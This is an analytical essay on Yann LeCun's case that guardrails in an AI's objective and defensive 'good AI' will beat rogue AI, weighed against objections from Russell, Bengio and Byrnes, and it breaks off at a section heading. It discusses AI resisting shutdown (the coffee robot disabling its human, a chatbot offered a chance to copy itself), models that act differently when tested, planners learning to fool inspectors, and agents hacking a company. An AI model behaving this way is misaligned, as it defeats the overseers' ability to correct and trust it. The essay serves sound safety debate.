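# Yann LeCun's case that defensive AI and guardrails will defeat rogue AI

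## LeCun's first arguments for defensive AI, 2016–2019

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They won it for their research on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on which today's AI is built. Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, lists him as founding director of Meta's AI research lab from 2013, Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, and now executive chairman of AMI Labs. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply worried about AI.

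LeCun's case against the danger of rogue AI rests on three claims. The first is that engineers will build guardrails into any powerful AI. The second is that if a dangerous system appears anyway, the many people with good intentions will have better AI than the few with bad intentions, and will use it to stop that system. The third is that open source keeps the well-intentioned side ahead.

A rogue AI is a system that pursues harmful goals outside human control, whether by accident or because someone built it to. An AI's objective is the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. A guardrail, in LeCun's sense, is a term or limit in that objective that rules out or penalises harmful actions. Defensive AI is AI used to detect, block or disable harmful AI systems or attacks made with AI.

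### The car without brakes

LeCun set out an early version of the argument on Facebook in February 2016. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, reprinted and answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

LeCun thought an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely, and decades away if it came at all. He wrote that building a robot that takes over the world would require a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like giving a car a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off and leaving out the brakes. He made a similar comparison in Seoul in October 2026, telling reporters that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to 박's (2026) Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

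In the 2016 post, LeCun also proposed a defence for readers who were still worried. Engineers were already good at building machines that beat humans at one narrow task, such as playing chess or recognising plant species, but nobody knew how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human abilities. If someone did build a malevolent AGI, LeCun wrote, the rest of the world would only need a narrow AI whose sole purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing resources the narrow AI would win, because it could devote everything to the attack while the AGI had to put some of its effort into taking over the world.

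LeCun put the whole post inside a tag that read "not being really serious". Muehlhauser thought only the remedy was a joke and did not respond to it. That is a pity, because LeCun made the same argument three years later without the tag.

Muehlhauser replied to the rest of LeCun's argument that people who worried about AI also expected it to take decades, and that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine. They feared one that does harm as a side effect. He quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Suppose a system can adjust *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the other *n* − *k* free variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." A self-driving car told only to minimise travel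 time treats passenger safety as a free variable. This is a harder problem than the missing brakes in LeCun's car, which anyone would notice, because a missing variable is one the designer did not think to write down.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

On 26 September 2019, LeCun returned to the subject in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together among our primate ancestors, because intelligence helped an animal rise in the group and reproduce. But in their view intelligence is a means, like horns or claws, and does not supply the goal. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have only the goals that people give them.

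LeCun and Zador cited other intelligent species as evidence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. They wrote that dominance correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence, and that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest. Business Insider reported that LeCun later made the same point to the Financial Times, using Albert Einstein as his example.

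The article did acknowledge other dangers: AI weapons, failures in life-critical applications, lost jobs and wider inequality. It even accepted that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command.

The biology is sound but limited. The article also reports that male elephants and male orangutans fight over females. These species fight when there is something scarce to win, and LeCun's critics were making a similar argument about machines.

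### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed in the comments. Elliot Olds, a commenter, opened with an objection he thought LeCun had never addressed. He argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it could not make money while off. Survival here is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, above all survival and power.

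Russell reduced this to a toy problem using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent picks actions, chance affects what follows, and the agent collects rewards. In his version, a robot earns its only reward by fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off on the way. The robot also has a button that switches off the human.

If the reward for delivering the coffee is 1 and the probability of a shutdown is *p*, a robot that leaves the button alone has an expected reward of 1 − *p*. Pressing the button guarantees delivery and a reward of 1, so the best plan includes pressing it whenever *p* is above zero. The robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to choose this plan, because its reward counts the coffee and not the human.

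Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best solution in the real world, because they retaliate. He argued that a robot strong enough to ignore retaliation would have endless other ways to keep itself switched on, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

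LeCun replied that simple terms in the objective prevent all this. If the objective in the toy problem subtracts a penalty *c* for harming the human, pressing the button earns 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves it alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. So LeCun is right that one guardrail can stop the robot from pressing the button. But the penalty does not apply to Zador's force field, which harms nobody, so the robot still gains *p* by putting it up. Someone has to think of the force field and add another term. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

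Hinton has since sided with Russell, arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. The magazine was sceptical of his evidence, a test in which a chatbot faced shutdown. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then given it an email describing both the shutdown and a way to copy itself elsewhere. Like the coffee robot, the chatbot had an order it could not carry out if it was shut down, so the test is weak evidence about systems without such an order.

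### LeCun's five answers

When Bengio asked for a response to the coffee robot, LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to survive is gone and you can turn it off.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only an incompetent one would leave out a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turns up. Education and law do this job for humans.
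4. Physics limits every machine, and a very intelligent one would be large and hungry for power, which exposes it to physical attack.
5. A second machine, built solely to neutralise the evil one, will win "every time" if it has similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones".

He described these as escalating solutions. Guardrails come first, and the rest is there in case they fail.

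Turning a robot off after its errand does not help with Russell's robot, which presses its button during the errand, or with Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. From 2022 onward, LeCun developed the two answers about safeguards into his design for guardrails.

He had explained the physics in another part of the thread, which Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* preserves. Heat limits how much computing fits into a given volume, while energy and the speed of light limit communication. A commenter doubted that anyone could predict a mind so much more intelligent than ours. LeCun replied that a virus cannot predict your behaviour either, but it can still kill you. For the same reason, he argued, a second AI whose only purpose was to disable the first would "almost certainly succeed".

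Both parts of this argument have gaps. The physical argument is about one machine in one place, but software that can copy itself to other computers has no single body to attack. The virus kills because its ancestors evolved through trial and error in an enormous number of hosts, whereas a defender facing the first rogue superintelligence would have had no such practice.

### Do specialised machines beat general ones?

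The fifth answer contains the idea of defensive AI, and LeCun still defends its premise. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does better on one kind of problem by making assumptions that fit it. They add that resources are finite, so a system that covers many unrelated tasks has less capacity for each, and that training on conflicting tasks can make a system worse at them. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures by doing only that task.

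This supports "often" rather than "always". The theorem covers all possible problems, but the problems people care about have much in common. According to the paper itself, learning several tasks together can help when they share structure.

Specialist models have beaten general ones in some tests and lost in others. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a model that OpenAI tuned for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and equipped with hand-made strategies for choosing its submissions. It scored 213 points. A later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems without those strategies, under the same limit of 50 submissions. The gold medal line was about 360. In laboratory science, Han, Zhang and colleagues found in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) that 24 general models averaged 37.3% on the paper's questions, against 25.0% for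 four science specialists. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that a general model scored 78.14 on a protein task where a biology specialist trained on the same underlying data scored 2.57.

On the other side, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a small specialist model that scored 88.0% on neuroscience questions requiring five linked steps. Google's far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training in the subject, scored 82.2%.

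None of these comparisons gave the two sides equal computing, which is LeCun's condition. o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and Intern-S1-Pro was larger than its rival. They do suggest that size can outweigh specialisation, so LeCun's argument depends heavily on the two sides having "similar amounts of computing resources". He did not explain who would guarantee that parity. His 2016 reason for expecting the defensive AI to win, that the rogue AI must divide its effort, fails if the rogue deals with the defender first and pursues world domination later.

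The best evidence for LeCun's claim comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go AI. The program used less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It plays Go badly and loses even to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring of its stones be captured. The specialist won with far less computing than its target, which is a stronger result than LeCun claimed.

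But the researchers' program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network at will, which defenders may not be able to do with a rogue AI. They might manage it if the AI were a known model that didn't change, but it would be very hard if the AI came from a secret project or kept changing.

The result also counts against LeCun's argument, because a defensive AI can have hidden weaknesses too. KataGo's developers trained it to resist the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. Another adversary, using a different attack, beat a stronger network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when that network searched heavily before each move. A rogue AI, or a person helping one, could look for similar weaknesses in a defensive AI.

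Go is also a very narrow contest, with fixed rules and one visible opponent. A rogue AI might break into networks, deceive people or copy itself abroad, and a defender would have to be good at countering all of that. Such a defender would have a specialised purpose but general abilities, which reduces the advantage LeCun was counting on.

### Who keeps the defenders in check?

Zador had suggested "protector robots" that exist only to stop other robots from killing humans, and are at least as well armed as those robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve", a jab at the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, for its belief that armed good people provide protection. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and their objectives could be wrong in the same way as anyone else's, so people might end up worse off.

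LeCun answered that defensive AI would resemble the police more than the military, with jurisdiction over AI systems and never over humans. He used the police comparison again in 2024. This defines what a defender is supposed to do, but whether it stays within its jurisdiction still depends on guardrails, which now have to work in a machine built to overpower other machines.

Bengio then raised the possibility of AI clever enough to foil our attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that we could then build equally powerful AI to set the objective for us, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, such as fake photographs, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in turn learns to make fakes that the discriminator mistakes for real.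 The discriminator thus serves as the generator's objective, so no human has to write one.

Bengio was not reassured. He said that learned critics tend to be biased. For that reason, engineers using actor-critic methods, where one network scores another's actions, use the critic as a baseline to stabilise training rather than as the objective. Similarly, a generator trained against a discriminator that has stopped learning ends up producing only the kind of output that the discriminator rates highest. An AI supervisor would face the same problem, because the better the supervised system is at optimising, the more likely it is to find its supervisor's errors. Bengio saw this as a reason for more research and did not think it made the idea hopeless.

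### Correctable objectives, and the cost of a mistake

Part of the debate concerned Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun said that objectives need quick correction when problems surface, and that Facebook had done this by ceasing to maximise clicks several years earlier and later dropping time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because Facebook's platform was not very smart but reached billions of people, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, saying that every society fixes its rules when bad side effects emerge.

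LeCun also held that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell asked who had designed climate change. He argued that fossil-fuel companies had pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outmanoeuvred everyone else.

LeCun's final argument was that the whole discussion was premature, like arguing about "the sex of angels", because no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. That objection no longer holds, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were preventable, that the test environments were leaky, and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which Russell could have said as a warning.

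Near the end, LeCun listed the points he thought both sides accepted. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. It should also be easy to train the finer points through interaction, much as parents teach children. Bengio agreed. Russell wanted to go further and build machines that are uncertain about their objective, so that they leave alone anything whose value they cannot determine.

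They disagreed about how much harm an early mistake could do. LeCun expected mistakes, "as with any new technology", and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings. He saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio thought LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with human survival at stake. He also worried that someone would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous AI whatever safeguards existed. He wrote that mistakes used to stay small and local because the humans who made them were weak. As agents grow more powerful, they find it easier to exploit a flawed objective and each flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to notice and react.

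## Guardrails built into an AI's objective, from the 2022 design onward

In 2019 LeCun said that safeguards belong in the objective, but he had no detailed design for a machine that would follow them. LeCun (2022) set one out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He later named the approach objective-driven AI, in which a system searches for the actions that best satisfy its objective, including its guardrails. In January 2017 slides titled *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) had already drawn an agent whose objective was partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable.

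### How the machine picks an action

The machine relies mainly on four parts to choose its actions. Perception turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module gives each predicted state a number, with higher numbers for worse states. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. The machine carries out only the first action or two before it takes in new sensor data and makes a new plan.

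Control engineers have long used this loop, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's main change is that the machine learns its world model, largely from observation, instead of using equations that engineers wrote by hand.

In his talks of 2023 and 2024 he divided the cost into a task and its guardrails. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, applied the guardrails to the whole predicted path, so that a robot pays for a dangerous moment on the way to a good result. As a formula, the machine looks for the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, … that minimise

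Σₜ [ *C*(*s*ₜ) + *w*₁*G*₁(*s*ₜ) + *w*₂*G*₂(*s*ₜ) + … ]

where *s*ₜ is the predicted state at step *t*, *C* is the task cost, each *G* is the cost of breaking one guardrail, and each weight *w* sets how much that guardrail counts.

The 2022 paper also divides the cost module into a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which holds basic drives such as avoiding damage, and a trainable critic. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost so that the machine need not simulate the distant future in full. It learns by comparing remembered states with the intrinsic costs that followed them. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, liken changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. Guardrails belong in the hard-wired part, so the machine can learn to predict harm better but cannot change what counts as harm. LeCun wanted this part closed to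 learning to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

Another module, the configurator, weakens that protection. It prepares the other modules for each task and can adjust the weights, and a guardrail with a weight of zero is switched off. LeCun saw some of this danger and wanted the configurator to have only simple control over the hard-wired terms, because complex control might make the guardrails hard to manage. But he called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to set subgoals.

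The machine can also act by reflex. Because planning is slow, it trains a quick policy to imitate its plans, and that policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A policy trained on safe plans will usually act safely, but no guardrail checks its actions when it acts by reflex.

### Penalties and limits

In an invented example, a robot has two plans for carrying a tray across a room. The guardrail is a penalty for injuring someone, which the robot multiplies by each plan's predicted chance of injury.

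| | Task cost | Predicted chance of injury | Total with a penalty of 1,000 | Total with a penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 2 | 0.001 | 3 | 12 |
| Slow plan | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot takes the fast plan when the penalty is 1,000 and the slow one when it is 10,000, with the switch at 3,000. So the guardrail works only if someone has set a high enough penalty for an injury, in the same units as a few seconds' delay.

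Under a strict limit, the robot doesn't weigh risk against time. It rejects every plan whose predicted risk exceeds the limit, however much time the plan would save. With a limit of zero, it would choose the slow plan in this example. But in a real house almost every movement has some predicted risk, so a limit of zero could leave the robot unable to move. Its makers would have to permit some risk, which brings back part of the trade-off.

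In his slides, LeCun treats guardrails as costs to minimise, which makes them penalties, though at other times he describes them as limits. The slides also include the option of planning for the worst case instead of the average. The fast plan in the example would then have a cost of 1,002, even with the lower penalty, because the robot would count the injury as certain. Planning this way is safer, but the robot may refuse useful work because of very unlikely accidents.

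None of these methods helps if the world model leaves out the child in the room. The robot then predicts no injury, gives the fast plan a cost of 2 and finds that the plan breaks no limit.

### Why LeCun rules out language models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) called such models "doomed" and impossible to control. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500.

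The argument fails as a proof that language models cannot be made reliable, because its formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that no later token can correct a mistake. Models that check and revise their work violate the second assumption, and OpenAI's o3 scored above the gold medal threshold in olympiad programming, which requires long, exact answers.

LeCun makes a better argument by comparing guardrails with fine-tuning, the main way developers make a language model behave. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples or ratings of good behaviour. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026) records his argument, made in Montreal in February 2026, that some prompt can always get around fine-tuning. A guardrail in the planning loop applies to every plan whatever the prompt, so he called the design "safe by construction".

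This difference is real, since a prompt cannot delete a term from the cost function. But a misleading prompt or camera image can still give the machine a false picture of the world, and the guardrail is then evaluated using that picture. The reflex policy in LeCun's paper also skips the loop that chooses actions by minimizing the cost function.

Today's systems are also closer to LeCun's design than the slides suggest. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he acknowledges that in some systems a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network chooses the best. He considers this a very primitive form of search, but developers could put a guardrail in the second network.

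### What should the costs contain?

LeCun's design specifies where guardrails go in the system but does not explain how to write them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, objects that writing them is the hard part. The 2022 paper gives a short list of possible drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human suffering.

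Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity give a machine reasons to escape human control. A robot that dislikes an empty battery, and suspects its owners may not recharge it, does better by securing its own power supply, much as the coffee robot did by pressing its button. Designers may not be able to remove curiosity, because the machine may need it to learn.

The drives meant to make the AI kind have a different problem, because someone has to turn "the people nearby are happy" into a calculation. LeCun does not say how, so Byrnes guesses that people might rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and that engineers might train a network on the ratings and fix it permanently in the intrinsic cost. A machine could then score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on opioids, delirious and thanking it.

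That network would have to score scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic plans that nobody has tried. Both will make mistakes, and an actor searching for the lowest cost will tend to find them, as Bengio warned of learned critics in 2019.

Shuran Song, who works on robot learning, described a small case of an AI exploiting a badly written objective at the Montreal workshop. Song's team trained a robot policy inside a learned world model, with separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object. The policy got stuck at picking up. The system used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which LeCun wants to keep to a minimum, but an actor that searches for low-cost actions can exploit a badly written objective too.

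Byrnes does not think the problem is unsolvable. Most humans have kind impulses, so some mechanism must produce them, but he argues that nobody yet knows how to write it as code.

The design also has a more favourable reading, because the machine's plan exists as a series of predicted states before it acts. If engineers can learn to read those states, a separate program could inspect each plan and block any that leads to disaster. Engineers would also know that the machine chose a plan because it predicted a low cost.

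This depends on the parts keeping separate functions. LeCun wants error signals to pass between all of them during training, which might lead the world model to influence the choice of plan as well as predict its results. A very capable planner might also learn what the inspector looks for. Even so, an explicit plan gives engineers something to check, which is an advantage if the design works.

### Turbojets and step-by-step correction

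LeCun does not expect anyone to get the guardrails right the first time. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he suggested one guardrail to make the machine obey humans and another to stop it from obeying if that would hurt other humans, "within limits". When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun agreed that there would be some. He said there was no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof that a system is safe. He expected developers to correct a guardrail when a machine did something unexpected, and then carry on.

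LeCun compared this to the development of the turbojet. Engineers made jet engines extraordinarily reliable by refining them over decades, without finding a general principle of jet safety. He added that engine makers have no separate safety group, because a better engine is also a safer one. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill us all. He argued that machines would reach the intelligence of a cat or a parrot long before they reached ours, and that their makers would learn to build guardrails along the way.

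The comparison with aircraft engines leaves out the regulators who certify an engine before it carries passengers. It also works best for failures that are visible and limited. A faulty engine can bring down an aircraft, but it does not search for gaps in its own safety rules the way a planner that minimises a cost function does in normal operation.

The need to correct faulty guardrails also fits badly with the 2022 paper, in which LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost closed to "external modifications" as well as to learning. LeCun could reply that only the machine's makers may edit its costs, not the machine or its users. But a machine that plans by its present costs may have a reason to prevent such edits, unless one of those costs makes it accept correction.

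Step-by-step correction also depends on seeing how a machine really behaves. At the Montreal workshop, according to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, Bengio pointed to reports that frontier AI systems detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Jet engineers did not face this problem, because an engine cannot detect a test.

Those systems do not follow LeCun's design, so the reports do not test it. But a planner with a good enough world model might also learn to tell a test from real use, and its makers would then correct only the behaviour it showed during tests.

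### Submission, empathy and kitchen knives

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes him as wanting systems that can only pursue "objectives we give them, subject to guardrails".

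LeCun's two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, and he wanted many simple rules beneath them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm when people are nearby, especially if you are holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thought such rules would play the same role in machines as instincts do in animals.

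The knife rule is easier to write than a rule for empathy or submission. If the world model predicts where the arm, the knife and the people will be, a few lines of code can penalize bringing them close together. Byrnes's objection applies to empathy, for which nobody has a similar calculation. Submission is also hard to define, because people give conflicting orders and some orders are harmful.

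LeCun also did not address a disagreement with Hinton, who had argued that keeping machines permanently submissive will not work and wanted them to care about people for that reason. Submission is the first guardrail on LeCun's list. If Hinton is right, LeCun's design depends heavily on empathy, the guardrail he has explained least.

### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio would remove the AI's goals. At the Montreal workshop, where LeCun also spoke, he presented Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. He wants its predictions to be as neutral as a physics calculation of where a rock will land, which involves no preference about whether the rock hits anyone.

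Its training would start by rewriting the data. For example, "the earth is flat" would become a record that a certain author wrote it, which is true even though the claim is false. The system would then have to estimate how probable the claim is and why someone might have made it. It would learn only from how well it explains existing data, not from the effects of its predictions, so training would not reward it for steering events.

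Bengio also proposed measuring agency as the probability that a goal comes about when people use the predictor, minus the probability when it makes no prediction. A high score would suggest that the predictor was pushing the world towards the goal.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) offers a limited guarantee that people can trust what the system states with high confidence, although it may withhold what it knows. That would help anyone asking whether a planned action is dangerous. When someone at the workshop asked whether imperfect training might still produce hidden goals, Bengio replied that much of the work lies in designing the training to prevent them.

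Despite the argument about goals, both proposals separate prediction from motive. In LeCun's design, the world model predicts and the cost module supplies the goals. His guardrails lack something like a trustworthy predictor of harm, and Bengio intends his system as a safe component for building agents. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that Bengio now thinks the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be that reliable in practice and fear it may arrive too late to matter.

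The remaining disagreement is about what to build first. LeCun would build agents and improve their guardrails with experience, while Bengio wants a predictor people can trust before anyone relies on powerful agents.

### Has anyone tested the guardrails?

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion and says that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle show that current world models "stay brittle". In September Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

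AMI Labs appears to have published no test of guardrails in a working system. Such a test would have to show that a machine stays within its guardrails even when breaking them would help it do the task, and when someone is trying to fool its perception.

The planning half of the design works on a real robot. Mahmoud Assran, a researcher at Meta, told the Montreal workshop about V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the one whose result looks most like the picture. It moved a robot arm to within about 4 centimetres of its target, and it could pick up and place objects in a laboratory that was not in its training data.

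The robot planner built on V-JEPA 2 had an objective that measured only the distance from the goal picture, with no term for safety. It planned one step ahead and took 16 seconds to make each plan, during which a child could walk into the room. In tests of intuitive physics, V-JEPA 2 did well at recognising that hidden objects still exist but less well with collisions, which a robot must predict for a guardrail to stop it from hitting someone.

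## The claim of 2023–2024 that good actors' AI will beat bad actors' AI

In 2019 LeCun expected a defensive AI to win because it was specialised, but by 2023 he was giving a different reason. Before the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, where he argued that AI research poses no existential threat, the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023) asked him about bad actors who use AI to do harm. He answered that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded", so their AI will be more powerful.

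LeCun repeated the idea in posts on X from about October and November 2023, collected in a dataset on Hugging Face. In one, he replied to someone who had argued that an AI good at finding security flaws would soon make software much more secure. LeCun argued that an AI that can help attackers can also help defenders. In another post, he said AI is often the best countermeasure to cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

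LeCun gave the best-known version of this claim in a TIME interview on 26 January 2024, published that February: "it's my good AI against your bad AI." In March he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it would be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He gives the same answer whether someone built the dangerous system on purpose or by mistake.

The new version of LeCun's argument is easier to defend than the old one. It requires the good side to have more and better AI and to be able to turn that lead into protection. It no longer depends on specialists beating generalists every time, or on someone guaranteeing that both sides have equal computing power.

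### Why the good side should stay ahead

LeCun explained most of his reasoning to Fridman. He expects progress to be gradual, with no day on which someone switches on a superintelligent machine. He thinks many groups will build powerful systems, some will get the guardrails right, and people can use the safe systems against any that go rogue. He also expects new ideas to spread too quickly for anyone to get far ahead. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which he said others reproduced within three months without detailed information. In his view, once people know something is possible, they will put in the time to do it, and engineers take what they know from one company to the next.

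LeCun also argued that good actors have the advantage in numbers and money, and that throughout history every advance has met a countermeasure, in "a cat and mouse game".

Fridman objected that it had mattered very much who got nuclear weapons first. LeCun replied that AI would have no Manhattan Project, because progress would be continuous and would come from industry, with governments and armies far behind.

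Much depends on how gradually AI improves. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help against a rogue one. But he worries most about an algorithmic improvement that produces a major jump once someone runs it on the huge computing resources that already exist. Whoever controls that system would hold "something like dynamite", and nobody else could match it for a while. Under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a record of LeCun's 2023 argument with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one commenter agreed with LeCun that the most extreme versions of a sudden takeoff are very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10%. A few months might be enough to copy a Go program, but replacing the software in hospitals and power stations takes longer.

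LeCun's premises are also in tension. In one of the 2023 posts he wrote that closed labs will lose whatever lead they think they have, because people and ideas move around. Yet he told TIME that with fast, open progress the bad guys would "always trail behind". If ideas reach everyone within months, that includes bad actors. Computing power, money and skilled staff spread less easily, so his argument rests mainly on resources. Bengio partly agrees, since he expects rogue organisations working in secret to have less funding and fewer top scientists.

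Outnumbering rogue AIs helps defenders less than outspending them. Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A commenter on the exchange cited Garry Kasparov, who won a chess game against a large group of people led by four grandmasters. Another replied that most real work is more like fighting with spears, where each extra person adds strength. Both points can apply to defence, since a thousand AIs can check a thousand programs for flaws but may all miss a trick that only a cleverer AI would think of.

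### The assistant as a spam filter

LeCun's main example is manipulation. Fridman had asked about an AI so persuasive that a government could use it as a weapon. LeCun imagined one built for Vladimir Putin that tries to talk every American into voting the way Putin wants. By then, he argued, everyone will deal with the digital world through a personal AI assistant, so Putin's AI will be talking to the assistant. The assistant, he said, will be at least as smart, and will recognise the message as manipulation and hide it from the user, as a spam filter does with junk email.

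LeCun had a precedent in social media companies, which already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He told The Hub that in this area "AI is the solution, it's not the problem." Asked in another TIME interview whether he was satisfied with how much hate speech Facebook's systems caught, he said it was "far from perfect".

Defenders have unusual advantages against spam. Every message must pass through a channel the filter controls, the filter can learn from millions of examples, and a mistake wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. But an attack on a water supply doesn't pass through anyone's AI assistant, and the defender may see only one example.

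A hypothetical example shows how much the harm from a single failed defense matters. Suppose bad actors attack 1,000 targets, and defensive AI protects each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, 10 attacks succeed. The chance that every attack fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.996%.

Suppose a defence faces a thousand attacks and fails to stop 1 in 100. If the attacks are propaganda emails, ten people read some propaganda and the defence has done very well. If a single success could start a pandemic, the same defence is nearly useless. To bring the chance of any success down to 1%, the defenders would have to cut the failure rate to about 1 in 100,000. Having the better AI does not guarantee that, because the defenders have to stop every attack.

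The result changes if the targets share a weakness. Suppose all 1,000 people use the same assistant, and any given trick has a 1% chance of fooling it. A trick that fools the assistant then works against all 1,000 people, and an attacker who can try 100 unrelated tricks has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

Researchers use the term offence-defence balance for how hard it is to attack compared with preventing or repairing the damage. TIME asked LeCun what made him sure that attackers would not have the advantage. He said current systems were not smart enough to help much with biological weapons, but admitted that future ones were "a different story". He then argued that progress should be as open and fast as possible. That argument concerns who will have the better AI, and leaves open whether better AI would be enough to prevent or repair the damage.

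### Police without a monopoly on force

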